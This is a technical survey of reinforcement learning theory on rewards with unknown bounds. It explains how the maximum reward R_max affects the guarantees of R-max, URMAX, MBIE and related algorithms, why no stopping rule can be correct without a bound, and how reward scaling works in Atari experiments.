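# Reinforcement learning with unknown, bounded rewards: what the bound does for convergence and safety guarantees

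## Rewards, bounds and what a learning guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the program (the "learner" or "agent") receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. It usually starts without information about how its actions change its surroundings or what rewards they bring. Theorists have nonetheless proved that certain algorithms learn to act well, and how quickly they do so. These proofs typically assume that rewards lie in a range fixed beforehand, most often from 0 to 1. Any known range can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but this requires knowing the range, which is information about the world that a learner may not have.

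### Decision processes and bandits

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for which state comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a given state is the total discounted reward that a learner following it can expect from there on. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, since it sets the time scale over which future rewards still matter. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. Many papers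 instead use no discount and divide time into episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon.

If no single reward exceeds R_max, no policy can be worth more than R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1 − γ). This ceiling is V_max; for episodes of H steps, it is H times R_max. At γ = 0.99, overstating R_max by one unit overstates V_max by 100. Errors in the rewards can grow by the same factor. Chen and colleagues show that if two MDPs differ only in their rewards, and by at most x, a policy's value differs between them by at most x/(1 − γ).

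An MDP with a single state is a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing which arm to pull in a row of slot machines. There are no transitions to learn, so the only unknown is each arm's average reward. In their chapters on MDPs, Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function and has to learn only the transitions, an assumption they describe as inessential. Questions about unknown rewards appear in their simplest form in their treatment of bandits, because only the rewards are uncertain there.

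### What counts as learning well

The shortfall at step t, written Δ_t, is the value of the best policy from the current state minus the value of the policy the learner is following at that step. A policy is ε-optimal if its shortfall is at most ε.

Regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. For discounted MDPs, *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) defines it as the sum Δ_1 + … + Δ_T over the first T steps. A regret bound is useful when it grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per step then shrinks to zero.

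The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps at which Δ_t exceeds ε. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, take this definition from Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number be below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the effective horizon.

A third kind of guarantee applies to the policy an algorithm returns when it stops learning. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (2022) divides such an algorithm into a sampling rule (what to try next), a stopping rule (when to stop) and a decision rule (which policy to return), and requires the returned policy to be ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Mistakes made before stopping matter only because they take time. If several policies are ε-optimal, the algorithm may return any of them, and *Optimal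 Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a lower bound on the number of samples that depends on whichever of them is easiest to identify.

A learner can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. With ε = 0.1, a learner that falls short by 50 on 100 steps and is perfect otherwise has a sample complexity of 100 and a regret of 5,000. A learner that falls short by 0.2 on 10,000 steps and is perfect otherwise has a higher sample complexity, 10,000, but a lower regret, 2,000.

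A bound on the number of steps with a large shortfall implies a regret bound, but a weaker one than can be proved directly. If a learner's shortfall exceeds ε on at most C/ε² steps, each of those steps adds at most V_max to its regret and every other step adds at most ε, so its regret over T steps is at most (C/ε²)V_max + εT. With the best choice of ε, this bound grows as T^(2/3). *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) directly proves a regret bound that grows as √T, an improvement by a factor of T^(1/6). Chen and colleagues convert in the other direction, using an episodic regret bound to give a guarantee for a single policy. They run the algorithm for K episodes and pick one of the K policies at random. That policy's expected shortfall is the expected regret divided by K, and with probability at least 1 − δ its actual shortfall is at most 1/δ times that.

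Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, proved that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and, for small enough ε, a finite bound on its sample complexity across all two-armed bandits with win-or-lose rewards. Sublinear regret requires the learner to keep returning to the apparently worse arm forever, in case it was wrong, and a finite bound on the number of errors rules that out.

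Convergence in the limit is an older standard than the three guarantees above. Strehl and colleagues point out that early proofs of convergence to the optimal values guarantee nothing after a finite amount of experience. A learner that acted at random for a billion steps and only then began to learn would still converge. In that sense convergence is weaker than each of the three guarantees, but none of them implies it. Dann and colleagues note that a learner can meet its sample complexity bound and stay ε/2 short of the optimum in every episode, and that a learner with small regret may play the worst policy infinitely often, though only at ever longer intervals. They instead bound the number of errors for every ε at once, which does imply convergence with high probability.

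### Why papers set rewards between 0 and 1

Chen and colleagues normalise rewards to the interval [0, 1] "without loss of generality". Strehl and colleagues specify in a footnote that this rescaling works when rewards lie between *known* constants.

If rewards run from 0 to R_max, dividing each one by R_max also divides every policy's value, and its shortfall from the best policy, by R_max. The ranking of policies doesn't change, and a policy that is ε-optimal in the original units is (ε/R_max)-optimal in the new ones. Rewards that run from m to M can be rescaled by subtracting m and then dividing by M − m, since the subtraction shifts every policy's value by the same amount. For example, if a single reward in a game can reach 1,000, someone who wants a policy within 10 points of the best has to set ε = 0.01 in a theorem that assumes rewards in [0, 1].

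The effect on the sample size can be large. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an algorithm for S states, A actions and horizon H needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. In the original units, this becomes SAH³R_max²/ε².

Dividing rewards by R_max loses nothing when R_max is known, since the normalised theorem is equivalent to the original. A learner that doesn't know R_max cannot do the division and, worse, cannot work out which ε to set. If its guess for R_max is too low, some rescaled rewards exceed 1 and the theorem no longer applies. If the guess is too high, the theorem applies, but with a stricter ε than necessary.

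Not every method has this problem. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on the probability that its outputs clear each reward threshold. Rescaling the rewards multiplies all the weights in its estimator by the same factor, and the estimator can take raw rewards from any bounded range. But it weighs rewards it has already sampled, while a learner that explores must also assign values to rewards it has not sampled.

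### Optimism and the untried action

Suppose a learner has two actions whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. It has tried the first 400 times, for an average reward of 0.6, and has never tried the second. If it always chooses the action with the best average so far, it will never try the second. If the second action's true average reward is 0.9, the learner loses about 0.3 per round forever, so its regret grows linearly.

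The standard remedy is optimism, which means treating a poorly known action as if its reward were the highest that the bound and the data allow. The learner then values the second action at 1, which is more than 0.6, so it tries that action. Either the action turns out to be good or its estimated reward falls.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which Chen and colleagues trace to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, uses statistics to set how fast the estimate comes down. It scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 log(T²/δ)/N), where N is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the first arm scores 0.6 + 0.28 = 0.88. If the second arm keeps averaging 0.2, its score drops below 0.88 after 69 pulls, and the learner returns to the first arm.

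UCB gives an arm with no pulls an infinite bonus, so it pulls every arm once at the start. This does not remove the need for an upper limit, because the bonus formula is scaled for noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the rewards vary a hundred times as much, the bonus has to be a hundred times as large, and the learner cannot tell this from one pull.

In an MDP with many states, an infinite score causes a further problem, because any action with even a slight chance of leading to an untried one would also have infinite expected value. The learner could not tell a short route to an untried action from a long detour, and it could never conclude that a reward it already knows is good enough. Algorithms for MDPs therefore give untried actions a finite value. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2018) describes R-max as starting with a model in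 which every action in every state returns the largest possible reward.

The upper limit on rewards still matters after the learner has tried an action many times. Suppose 100 pulls of an arm have all returned zero. An arm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reward on each pull would produce this result about nine times out of ten. If that reward cannot exceed 10, it adds at most 0.01 to the arm's average, and the learner can ignore it. If the reward could be a million, it could add 1,000. Without an upper limit, no number of zeros can establish whether the arm is worth pulling again.

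### Four things a learner may or may not know

The phrase "unknown rewards" covers several different situations. Take an arm that in fact pays between 0 and 10.

The learner usually knows the range of an arm's rewards but not the mean reward. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) handles unknown mean rewards in the typical way. For each mean, the learner keeps the set of values in [0, 1] that are consistent with its observations so far. The bounds 0 and 1 are fixed before the first observation.

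Now suppose the learner is given a reward bound of 1,000 instead of 10. The bound is loose but true, so the guarantees still hold. Oh and Iyengar list R_max among the arguments of a sample complexity bound and require that sample complexity bound to hold for every MDP with rewards up to R_max, including those whose rewards are all far below it. But a loose reward bound makes the learner spend time on actions that could never have been as good as it assumed.

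*Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) observes that theory usually assumes bounded rewards, even though the agent and the person running it may not know the bounds and so have to estimate them from samples. For deterministic dynamics, the paper gives a sample size that is enough to do this with high probability: (L·D/ε)^d · log(1/δ), where d is the number of dimensions of the state-action space, D is its diameter, and L is a limit on how steeply the reward can change between neighbouring points. Somebody still has to know L to tell whether the sample is large enough. In a finite MDP with no notion of neighbouring states, the rewards observed so far don't limit what an unobserved reward could be.

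Finally, the arm's reward might be at most 10, with no limit on losses. Optimism still works because rewards are bounded above, but values may no longer be finite. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) lets individual rewards be arbitrarily large in either direction, but still assumes that every action's average reward lies within a common bound and that the variance is finite. The paper notes that finite values can't be guaranteed without the bound on averages. Extreme individual rewards are therefore a much milder problem when average rewards are bounded.

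### Two meanings of "safe"

None of the three guarantees is a safety guarantee on its own. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't limit when the algorithm acts poorly, or how poorly it acts at those steps. Regret accounts for the size of errors but adds them all together, and Dann and colleagues object that in choosing drug treatments, a few severe complications are not the same as many minor side effects. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a clinical trial cannot keep assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm converges, and recommends guarantees on the final policy. Such guarantees protect patients treated after the trial but do little for those in it.

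"Safe" learning can mean that the learner obeys a constraint, such as a limit on expected cost, during learning as well as afterwards. It can also mean that no single loss is too large to make up. Bounding rewards above and below provides the second kind of safety without any added constraint. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the shortfall at any step is at most V_max, and the total shortfall from N errors is at most N times V_max. Without the lower bound, a learner may lose more from a single error than it can ever earn back.

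## 2002–2014: R-max and whether the maximum reward must be known

In 1998 Kearns and Singh published the first algorithm that provably gets close to the best possible reward in an unknown MDP within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Their algorithm, E³, explores for as long as it can do so efficiently, then switches to exploiting what it has learned. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) removed the switch. Its learner always follows the best policy for its current model, which is optimistic about unfamiliar actions. Many earlier algorithms had used optimism as a rule of thumb, without a proof that it worked. The proof for R-max requires the learner to know in advance the largest reward that a single step can bring.

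### The algorithm

Brafman and Tennenholtz describe R-max for games against an opponent. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action, and that case is enough here. The MDP has N states and k actions, with rewards between 0 and R_max. The algorithm aims for a high average reward per step, without discounting. A good policy's average may take time to settle, so the algorithm also takes as input a number T, the ε-return mixing time. From T steps onwards, the best policy's average reward is at least its long-run value minus ε, from any starting state.

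For each pair of a state and an action, called an entry, the learner stores the reward, a record of which states came next, and a label of either "known" or "unknown". It then proceeds as follows.

1. The learner builds a model with N + 1 states, the N real ones and a fictitious one. In this model every action in every state pays R_max and leads to the fictitious state, which the learner never leaves. All entries start out unknown.
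2. It computes the policy that earns the most over T steps in the model, and follows that policy for T steps or until another entry becomes known.
3. When it plays an entry for the first time, it copies the observed reward into the model. After every play it adds the next state to the entry's record.
4. When an entry has K1 visits on record, the learner labels it known and replaces the jump to the fictitious state with the transition frequencies it has observed. Then it returns to step 2.

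Suppose that R_max is 1, T is 20, and the learner knows an action that gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves it where it is. Repeating that action for a phase of 20 steps earns 12. If an unknown entry is five unrewarded steps away, going there is worth 15 in the model, so the learner goes. If the entry is nine unrewarded steps away, going there is worth only 11, so the learner stays. With R_max set to 10, going to that same distant entry would be worth 110. R_max therefore determines how far the learner will go, and how much known reward it will give up, to try an unknown entry.

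Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that an entry's reward is the same each time, so a single play is enough to learn it. Nearly all of the K1 visits serve to estimate the transitions. R-max needs an upper limit on the reward because of the entries that haven't been played and the states that a poorly estimated transition might lead to.

### Either good reward or new information

The proof's main lemma is that, in each phase of T steps, either the learner's expected average reward is within α of the best achievable, or the learner plays an unknown entry with probability at least α/R_max, where α can be any number between 0 and 1.

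To see why, assume for now that the model is exactly right about the known entries. The learner's policy earns at least as much in the model as the best policy earns in reality, because the model never understates a reward and the learner follows the policy that is best in the model. The model and reality agree about every path that avoids unknown entries. On a path that touches one, their average rewards differ by at most R_max. So if the learner touches an unknown entry with probability P, its real average reward is at most P·R_max below its average in the model. When P is below α/R_max, the learner's real average reward is therefore within α of the best policy's.

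The learner doesn't detect which of the two is happening, and it may even follow an optimal policy without ever establishing that it is optimal. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this "implicit" exploration.

With α = 0.05 and R_max = 1, a phase that earns too little has at least a 5% chance of reaching an unknown entry. With R_max = 10, this lower bound falls to 0.5%. The learner assigns ten times as much value to a small chance of reaching an unknown entry in the second case, so it may spend many more phases trying to reach one.

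### How many visits make an entry known

The learner estimates the transitions of known entries from a finite sample, so the model isn't exactly right about them. A second lemma shows that if every estimated transition probability is within ε/(NT·R_max) of the true value, then any policy's average reward over T steps in the model is within ε of its average in the real environment. The allowed error shrinks as R_max grows because an error in the probability of reaching a reward matters in proportion to the size of that reward.

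Brafman and Tennenholtz set the visit threshold at

K1 = max(⌈4NT·R_max/ε⌉³, ⌈−6 ln³(δ/(6Nk²))⌉) + 1,

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. Take N = 10, T = 20, ε = 0.1 and R_max = 1. The first term is 8,000³, or about 5 × 10¹¹ visits to each entry. With two actions and δ = 0.05 the logarithmic term is under 4,000, so it plays no part. If R_max is 10 instead, the first term becomes 80,000³, which is 1,000 times larger.

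These thresholds apply to a problem with ten states, and they are large partly because of the proof. Brafman and Tennenholtz use a Chernoff bound (a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true mean) to show that K visits give an error below K^(−1/3). The same bound can support a smaller error, close to K^(−1/2). Applying it directly to an accuracy of 1 in 8,000 gives about 10⁹ visits, roughly 500 times fewer, and the number then grows with the square of R_max.

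The total number of phases follows from the two lemmas. There are Nk entries and each needs K1 visits, so NkK1 visits to unknown entries are enough to learn the whole model. The proof uses α = ε/2. Every phase that earns too little therefore has at least an ε/(2R_max) chance of making one of these visits, and the expected number of such phases is at most

NkK1 · 2R_max/ε.

The number of phases grows like R_max⁴, with a factor of R_max³ from K1 and another R_max from the chance of exploring. In the example with two actions, this is about 2 × 10¹⁴ phases for R_max = 1 and 2 × 10¹⁸ for R_max = 10. Later analyses reduced the exponent to three and then to two.

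Achieving a high average reward takes longer still. The learner may earn nothing during L phases of learning, while the best policy earns up to R_max per step. Brafman and Tennenholtz run it for L·R_max/ε phases so that those losses lower the average by at most ε, which adds another factor of R_max. Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, an average reward within 2ε of the best that any policy with mixing time T can achieve, in a number of steps polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. They omit R_max from this list because they treat it as a constant.

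The theorem offers little protection against irreversible mistakes, because the learner can make up for what it lost while exploring only if it can get back from a bad state. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of a state with one good action, where every other action leads to a state of very low value. Because a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the good action on its first try, they measure a policy by its value from the worst starting state. They consider their results interesting mainly for problems in which every state can be reached from every other.

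### The conjecture

Brafman and Tennenholtz list the known R_max as one of their two central assumptions and add that they believe it can be removed. They had already shown how to do without knowing the mixing time T. The learner runs the algorithm as if T were 1, then 2, and so on. Once the guess reaches the true mixing time, every later guess is also large enough, and the later phases eventually make up for the losses of the early ones. The drawback is that the procedure never halts.

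They propose a different rule for R_max, in which the learner starts with some estimate and raises it whenever a reward is at least as large as the estimate. The model then always assigns unknown entries a higher reward than any the learner has received. But they say the rule needs "a more rigorous justification", because an estimate that is too low may not make the learner explore enough.

The worry is justified. Suppose the estimate is 1, T is 3,000, a known action gives a reward of 0.999 on every step, and every remaining unknown entry is at least ten steps away, with no reward on the way. Staying yields 2,997 over a phase, while the model predicts at most 2,990 for going to an unknown entry, so the learner stays. It never sees a reward of 1 and never raises the estimate, even if one of the unknown entries can lead to a state that gives a reward of 2 on every step. An estimate of 1.01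 would have been enough to make the learner explore.

A low estimate also makes the learner mark entries as known after too few visits, because the visit threshold K1 grows with the cube of R_max. If the true maximum is 1,000 and the estimate is 1, the learner marks an entry as known after about a billionth of the visits that the proof requires. It may then miss a rare transition to a state with a very large reward, and only that reward would have corrected the estimate.

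### URMAX and ever larger guesses

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives an answer while addressing another problem, in which the decision maker doesn't know all its available actions. For example, a humanoid robot has so many possible sequences of movements that its designers can't list the useful ones. The decision maker has an "explore" action that sometimes reveals a new action. Whether it can learn to act near-optimally depends on how quickly the chance of a discovery declines with repeated failures. If the chance on the t-th attempt is 1/(t + 1)², the decision maker has a better than even chance of never finding a missing action, however long it tries, and no algorithm can help. If the chances add up to infinity, the paper's algorithm, URMAX, learns to act near-optimally.

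URMAX adds to R-max a rule for how often to try the explore action and a way to run without knowing R_max, N, k and T. An inner procedure runs much like R-max, using guesses for all four. If it meets a reward above the guessed R_max, or more states or actions than guessed, it stops and an outer loop moves on to larger guesses. If it finishes, the learner follows the resulting policy for a long stretch and then raises all four guesses by 1. The whole process repeats forever.

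Unlike Brafman and Tennenholtz's rule, URMAX raises its guess of the maximum reward even when no reward has contradicted it. In the example with the known action that pays 0.999, URMAX would soon raise the guess from 1 to 2, and the distant entries would then look worth visiting.

The long stretch keeps each new test from spoiling the average. Even after the guesses have become large enough, the learner doesn't know it, so it goes on testing larger ones and may earn little while it does. Halpern and colleagues make it follow the current policy for at least

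2(Nk · max(K1(T + 1), K0))^(3/2) · R_max/ε

steps in each round, where K1(T + 1) is the visit threshold for the next value of T and K0 is the number of times it tries the explore action in each state. Take the earlier example again, with ten states, two actions, T = 20, ε = 0.1 and a true R_max of 10. If the learner knows all its states and actions from the start, its guesses for N, k, R_max and T begin at 10, 2, 1 and 1. Its guess for T reaches 20 in the twentieth round, when the guess for R_max is also 20 and the guess for N is 29. K1 is then about 10¹⁷, some 200 times what it would be with the correct values, and the formula asks for more than 10³² steps in that round alone. URMAX shows that the knowledge can be dispensed with in principle. Nobody could run it with these constants.

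What Halpern and colleagues mean by learning to play near-optimally needs to be stated exactly. For every ε, δ, T and starting state s, the learner must be able to find a policy π such that, for each MDP M compatible with what it knows, "there exists a time t_{M,ε,δ,T}" for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

U_M(s, π, t) ≥ Opt(M, ε, T) − ε for all t ≥ t_{M,ε,δ,T}.

U_M(s, π, t) is the average reward of π over t steps, and Opt(M, ε, T) is the best long-run average among policies with mixing time at most T. The subscript M on the time means that each MDP has its own time after which the learner does well. The learner doesn't know which MDP it is in, so it can't tell when that time has come.

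The theorem for URMAX has 2ε in place of ε. It describes the time as polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the mixing time, 1/ε and K0. This list omits R_max, although the theorem about the inner part of the algorithm includes it. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) also includes a bound R_max in its summary of the running time. R_max belongs in the list because the algorithm's guess for it starts at 1 and rises by 1 per round. If the true maximum is 1,000, the proof applies only after 999 increases.

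The paper is inconsistent about who settled the conjecture. In one passage, Halpern and colleagues write that Brafman and Tennenholtz "later show" that the learner doesn't need a bound on the reward. In another, they write that Brafman and Tennenholtz only believed this, and that it follows from the results on URMAX. The second version is correct. Brafman and Tennenholtz offered a rule and a reason to doubt it, but no proof. Both passages are still in a shorter version of the paper, *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014).

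### Why no stopping rule can be correct

A learner that explores forever is awkward for anyone who wants to test a policy, freeze it and then use it. But without a bound on rewards, no algorithm can determine when it has explored enough, as an example with two bandit arms shows.

In a two-armed bandit with bounded rewards, one arm always gives 0.5, and the other gives 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The second arm is better because its mean is 1, but the chance that its first 500 pulls all give 0 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. A learner that gives up on it after 500 zeros will usually choose the wrong arm. Waiting longer helps with this arm, but the large reward can be rarer and larger while still being bounded. If the second arm gives 10,000 with probability 0.0001, its mean is still 1 and the chance of 500 zeros is 0.95. If it gives a million with probability one in a million,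 the chance is 0.9995.

The same construction defeats every stopping rule, no matter how the rule decides when to stop. Suppose a rule eventually stops and names one arm as better, with probability of error at most δ for every pair of arms with bounded rewards. Consider first the safe arm and a dead arm that always gives reward 0, and let q be the probability that the rule stops and correctly names the safe arm. Because a rule that stops does so after finitely many pulls, for any η > 0 there is some n such that, with probability at least q − η, the rule names the safe arm after pulling the dead arm at most n times.

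If we replace the dead arm with one that pays 1/p with probability p, its mean is 1, so naming the safe arm becomes an error. The first n pulls of the new arm are all zeros with probability at least 1 − np, and in that case the learner gets the same observations as with the dead arm and behaves the same way. It therefore makes the error with probability at least q − η − np. Since p and η can be arbitrarily small, this bound gets arbitrarily close to q. The error probability may not exceed δ, so q is at most δ. In the original problem, naming the dead arm is an error, so that also has probability at most δ. The rule therefore stops with probability at most 2δ when the second arm is dead. With δ = 0.05, a correct rule runs forever at least 90% of the time on this problem, even though it looks easy.

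This also applies to MDPs with fixed rewards. The rare event can be a transition to a state where the next action gives a reward of 1,000, instead of a rare reward from the arm itself.

A learner that knows the bound can stop trying an arm after enough zeros in a row, and the number of zeros it needs grows in proportion to the bound. If no reward exceeds 1,000, an arm with a mean of at least 0.5 must give a positive reward with a probability of at least 1 in 2,000 per pull, so about 6,000 zeros in a row would have a less than 5% chance of happening. With a bound of a million, the learner would need six million zeros for the same confidence.

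Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, proved a related result for arms whose rewards have no upper limit. Any rule that stops with probability 1 and names the best arm with error probability at most δ, where δ is below one half, needs an infinite expected number of samples, even when the best arm leads by more than a fixed margin. The result covers classes of arms in which a tiny change to a distribution can raise its mean to any level. The size of the change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how easily samples can distinguish two distributions. The class of all light-tailed distributions with unbounded rewards is one of these, so the problem remains even when very large rewards are exponentially rare. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019), in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions*, extended the result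 to every arm other than the best one. They cite a related result from statistics by Bahadur and Savage, who proved in 1956 that there is no effective test of whether a mean is zero if all one knows is that the mean exists.

These theorems are about arms with unbounded rewards rather than bounded rewards with an unknown bound, but the mechanism is the same. In both cases, a small amount of probability can be moved to an enormous payoff, and the result is still a problem the learner has to handle. A finite sample will probably miss the change.

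Any assumption that prevents this can replace R_max. Agrawal and colleagues use a known bound on an average, such as the mean squared reward. The arm that gives a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.001 has a mean square of 1,000, and its rarer versions have mean squares of 10,000 and a million. A known bound of 1,000 therefore rules out the rarer versions. With such a bound, their algorithm stops, and its sample size matches the theoretical minimum in the limit of small δ.

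The learner doesn't always need to know a bound in advance. Kunsch, Novak and Rudolf (2018), in *Solvable Integration Problems and Optimal Sample Size Selection*, show that under certain assumptions, a sample size chosen from an estimate of the variance can guarantee a small error in the mean with high probability, even if the true variance is arbitrarily large. The guarantee depends on these assumptions because the estimate can be far too low. The arm that pays 1,000 has a variance of 999, but after 500 zeros the estimate is 0. Kunsch and colleagues also give examples of problems that no such method can solve.

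### Why this does not contradict URMAX

URMAX never stops or outputs an answer. It guarantees only that, for each problem, there is a time after which the average reward is good.

A much simpler learner has the same property on the two arms. It pulls the second arm at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and at all other steps pulls whichever arm has the better average so far. If the second arm always gives zero, the learner makes 1,000 of these scheduled pulls in the first million steps and loses 500 in total, or 0.0005 per step, and the loss per step keeps shrinking towards zero. If the second arm gives 1,000 with probability 0.001, the first reward takes about 1,000 pulls on average, or about a million steps. If it gives a million with probability one in a million, the first reward takes about 10¹² steps. The learner ends up preferring the better arm in all three problems without knowing any bound.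 But if the second arm has given only zeros after a million steps, the learner can't distinguish an arm that always gives zero from one that hasn't given a reward yet.

Whether R_max must be known depends on the guarantee. A learner can reach a near-optimal average in the long run without knowing R_max, but it needs R_max to calculate a deadline for reaching that average or to certify its policy when it stops. Brafman and Tennenholtz expected that a learner in an MDP with an unknown mixing time could often recognise that its model was accurate enough by bounding how much the unknown states could still contribute. That bound multiplies the chance of reaching those states by the most reward they could yield, so it also requires R_max. The guarantee for URMAX also doesn't bound how much reward the learner loses along the way, which bandit theorists later studied as regret with an unknown range.

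### Scaling by the first reward

By 2014 practitioners had a more immediate problem with reward scales. Many learning algorithms keep an estimated value for each action in each state. Optimistic initialisation, a simple way to make these algorithms explore, starts the estimates above the true values. How high they must start depends on the size of the rewards, which varies greatly between tasks.

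Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed setting the reward scale from the first nonzero reward. The learner divides every reward by the absolute value of that first one and starts all its value estimates at 1. Each untried action then looks as if it will bring one reward of the same size as the first.

Starting every estimate at 1 is hard when the learner computes values as a weighted sum of features of the screen, because the same weights give different values in different situations. Machado and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each reward r with r/|r₁| + (γ − 1), where r₁ is the first non-zero reward. With γ = 0.99 this subtracts 0.01 at every step, and the discounted sum of these subtractions is exactly 1. All true values fall by 1, so an initial estimate of 0 is as optimistic as an estimate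 of 1 was before, and weights of zero produce it everywhere. The learner doesn't need r₁ until it sees a non-zero reward. In tasks that end, the constant subtraction would encourage the learner to finish quickly, so they add a final penalty equal to what it would have lost by continuing to the time limit.

They tested the method on two Atari 2600 games with Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm for learning action values, using 28,672 yes-or-no features that record which colours appear in which part of the screen. They compared the method with ordinary Sarsa(λ) at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.50 and averaged each learning curve over 30 runs.

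In *Freeway* the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores 1 point per crossing. An episode lasts 8,195 steps, and a learner that acts at random has to choose "up" from 18 actions many times before it scores. Optimistic initialisation sped up learning at both learning rates, and did best at 0.01. In *Private Eye* the player travels across many screens, collecting rewards of 100 on the way to a much larger one at the end, and loses points to enemies. The optimistic learner was more reckless in this game and took much longer to recognise bad states. At the higher learning rate, it also received rewards of a size that ordinary Sarsa(λ) never received.

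Two games are weak evidence, and the method has no guarantee like that of R-max. In effect, it takes the first reward as its estimate of R_max and never revises it. Machado and colleagues call their optimism "mild" because the return it initially predicts is one reward of that size, whereas V_max would be 100 times as large at γ = 0.99. If the first reward is small and the important one is a thousand times larger, the learner has the problem that Brafman and Tennenholtz worried about. *Private Eye* is a game of this sort.

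Deep reinforcement learning researchers mostly took a cruder approach and clipped all Atari rewards to the range from −1 to 1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that the agent then cannot distinguish a reward of 1,000 from a reward of 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) argues that clipping can change what the agent learns to do and relies on knowledge about Atari. It proposes adjusting the scale continually during learning instead.

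Adaptive scaling depends on the rewards seen so far, so *Return-based Scaling* (2021) has to treat two situations separately. Before the first reward, there is nothing to divide by, so the method uses the noise level of the untrained network. When a reward is much larger than any before it, the scale has to change before the agent learns from that reward, or the update could be enormous. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still scales its exploration bonus by the average absolute clipped reward in the current batch, with a minimum of 0.0001, so the bonus is small in games where rewards are rare.

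## 2005–2013: What a loose upper bound costs in samples

The guarantee for R-max still holds when R_max is loose, but it requires more samples. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's original analysis, the number of learning phases grows with the fourth power of R_max. Later papers lowered that power or changed how the learner uses the bound.

### Where the powers of R_max come from

Most papers hide the effect of R_max by setting it to 1. Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, write it out. For S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their version of Strehl and colleagues' result limits the sample complexity of R-max to the order of

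S²A · R_max³ / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

Two of the three powers of R_max come from m, the number of visits after which the learner treats a state-action pair as known. Strehl and colleagues need each pair's transition probabilities to be accurate to about ε(1 − γ)/V_max, because a wrong prediction about the next state can throw off the value estimate by up to V_max, and such errors add up over the horizon. Estimation errors shrink as 1/√m, so m has to grow as V_max²/(ε²(1 − γ)²), which equals R_max²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). Learning the average rewards takes fewer visits, so m would still grow as R_max² even if the learner knew the reward of every action it had tried.

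The remaining power of R_max comes from the chance of reaching an unknown pair. As in the original proof, a policy that falls short by more than ε must have at least about an ε/V_max chance of reaching an unknown pair within roughly one effective horizon. The learner may therefore need V_max/ε attempts for each useful visit, each lasting about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Multiplying these factors by m gives R_max³/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

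Model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which Strehl and Littman introduced in 2005, reduces its optimism gradually. In the variant that Rao and Whiteson describe, the learner adds a bonus of β/√n to the estimated value of a state-action pair it has visited n times. The guarantee has the same powers as R-max's but slightly worse logarithmic factors.

*Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) modifies R-max so that it never stops collecting data. Whenever the modified algorithm, MoR-MAX, has m new visits to a state-action pair, it may build a trial model from those visits alone, and it adopts that model only if the pair's estimated value doesn't rise. The model has to be accurate only for the value functions that the algorithm computes, so smaller batches of visits are enough. The stated bound is on the order of SA · R_max²/(ε²(1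 − γ)⁶), which has one less power of R_max and one less factor of S than the bound for R-max.

The proof of this bound has a gap, because it relies on a lemma that Szita and Szepesvári state without proof. The lemma puts a limit of order SAmH² on the number of steps at which the learner has a chance above roughly ε/V_max of meeting a poorly modelled pair within the next H steps, where H is the effective horizon times a logarithm. This limit includes no factor for the chance of reaching an unknown pair, and both powers of R_max in the final bound come from the batch size m.

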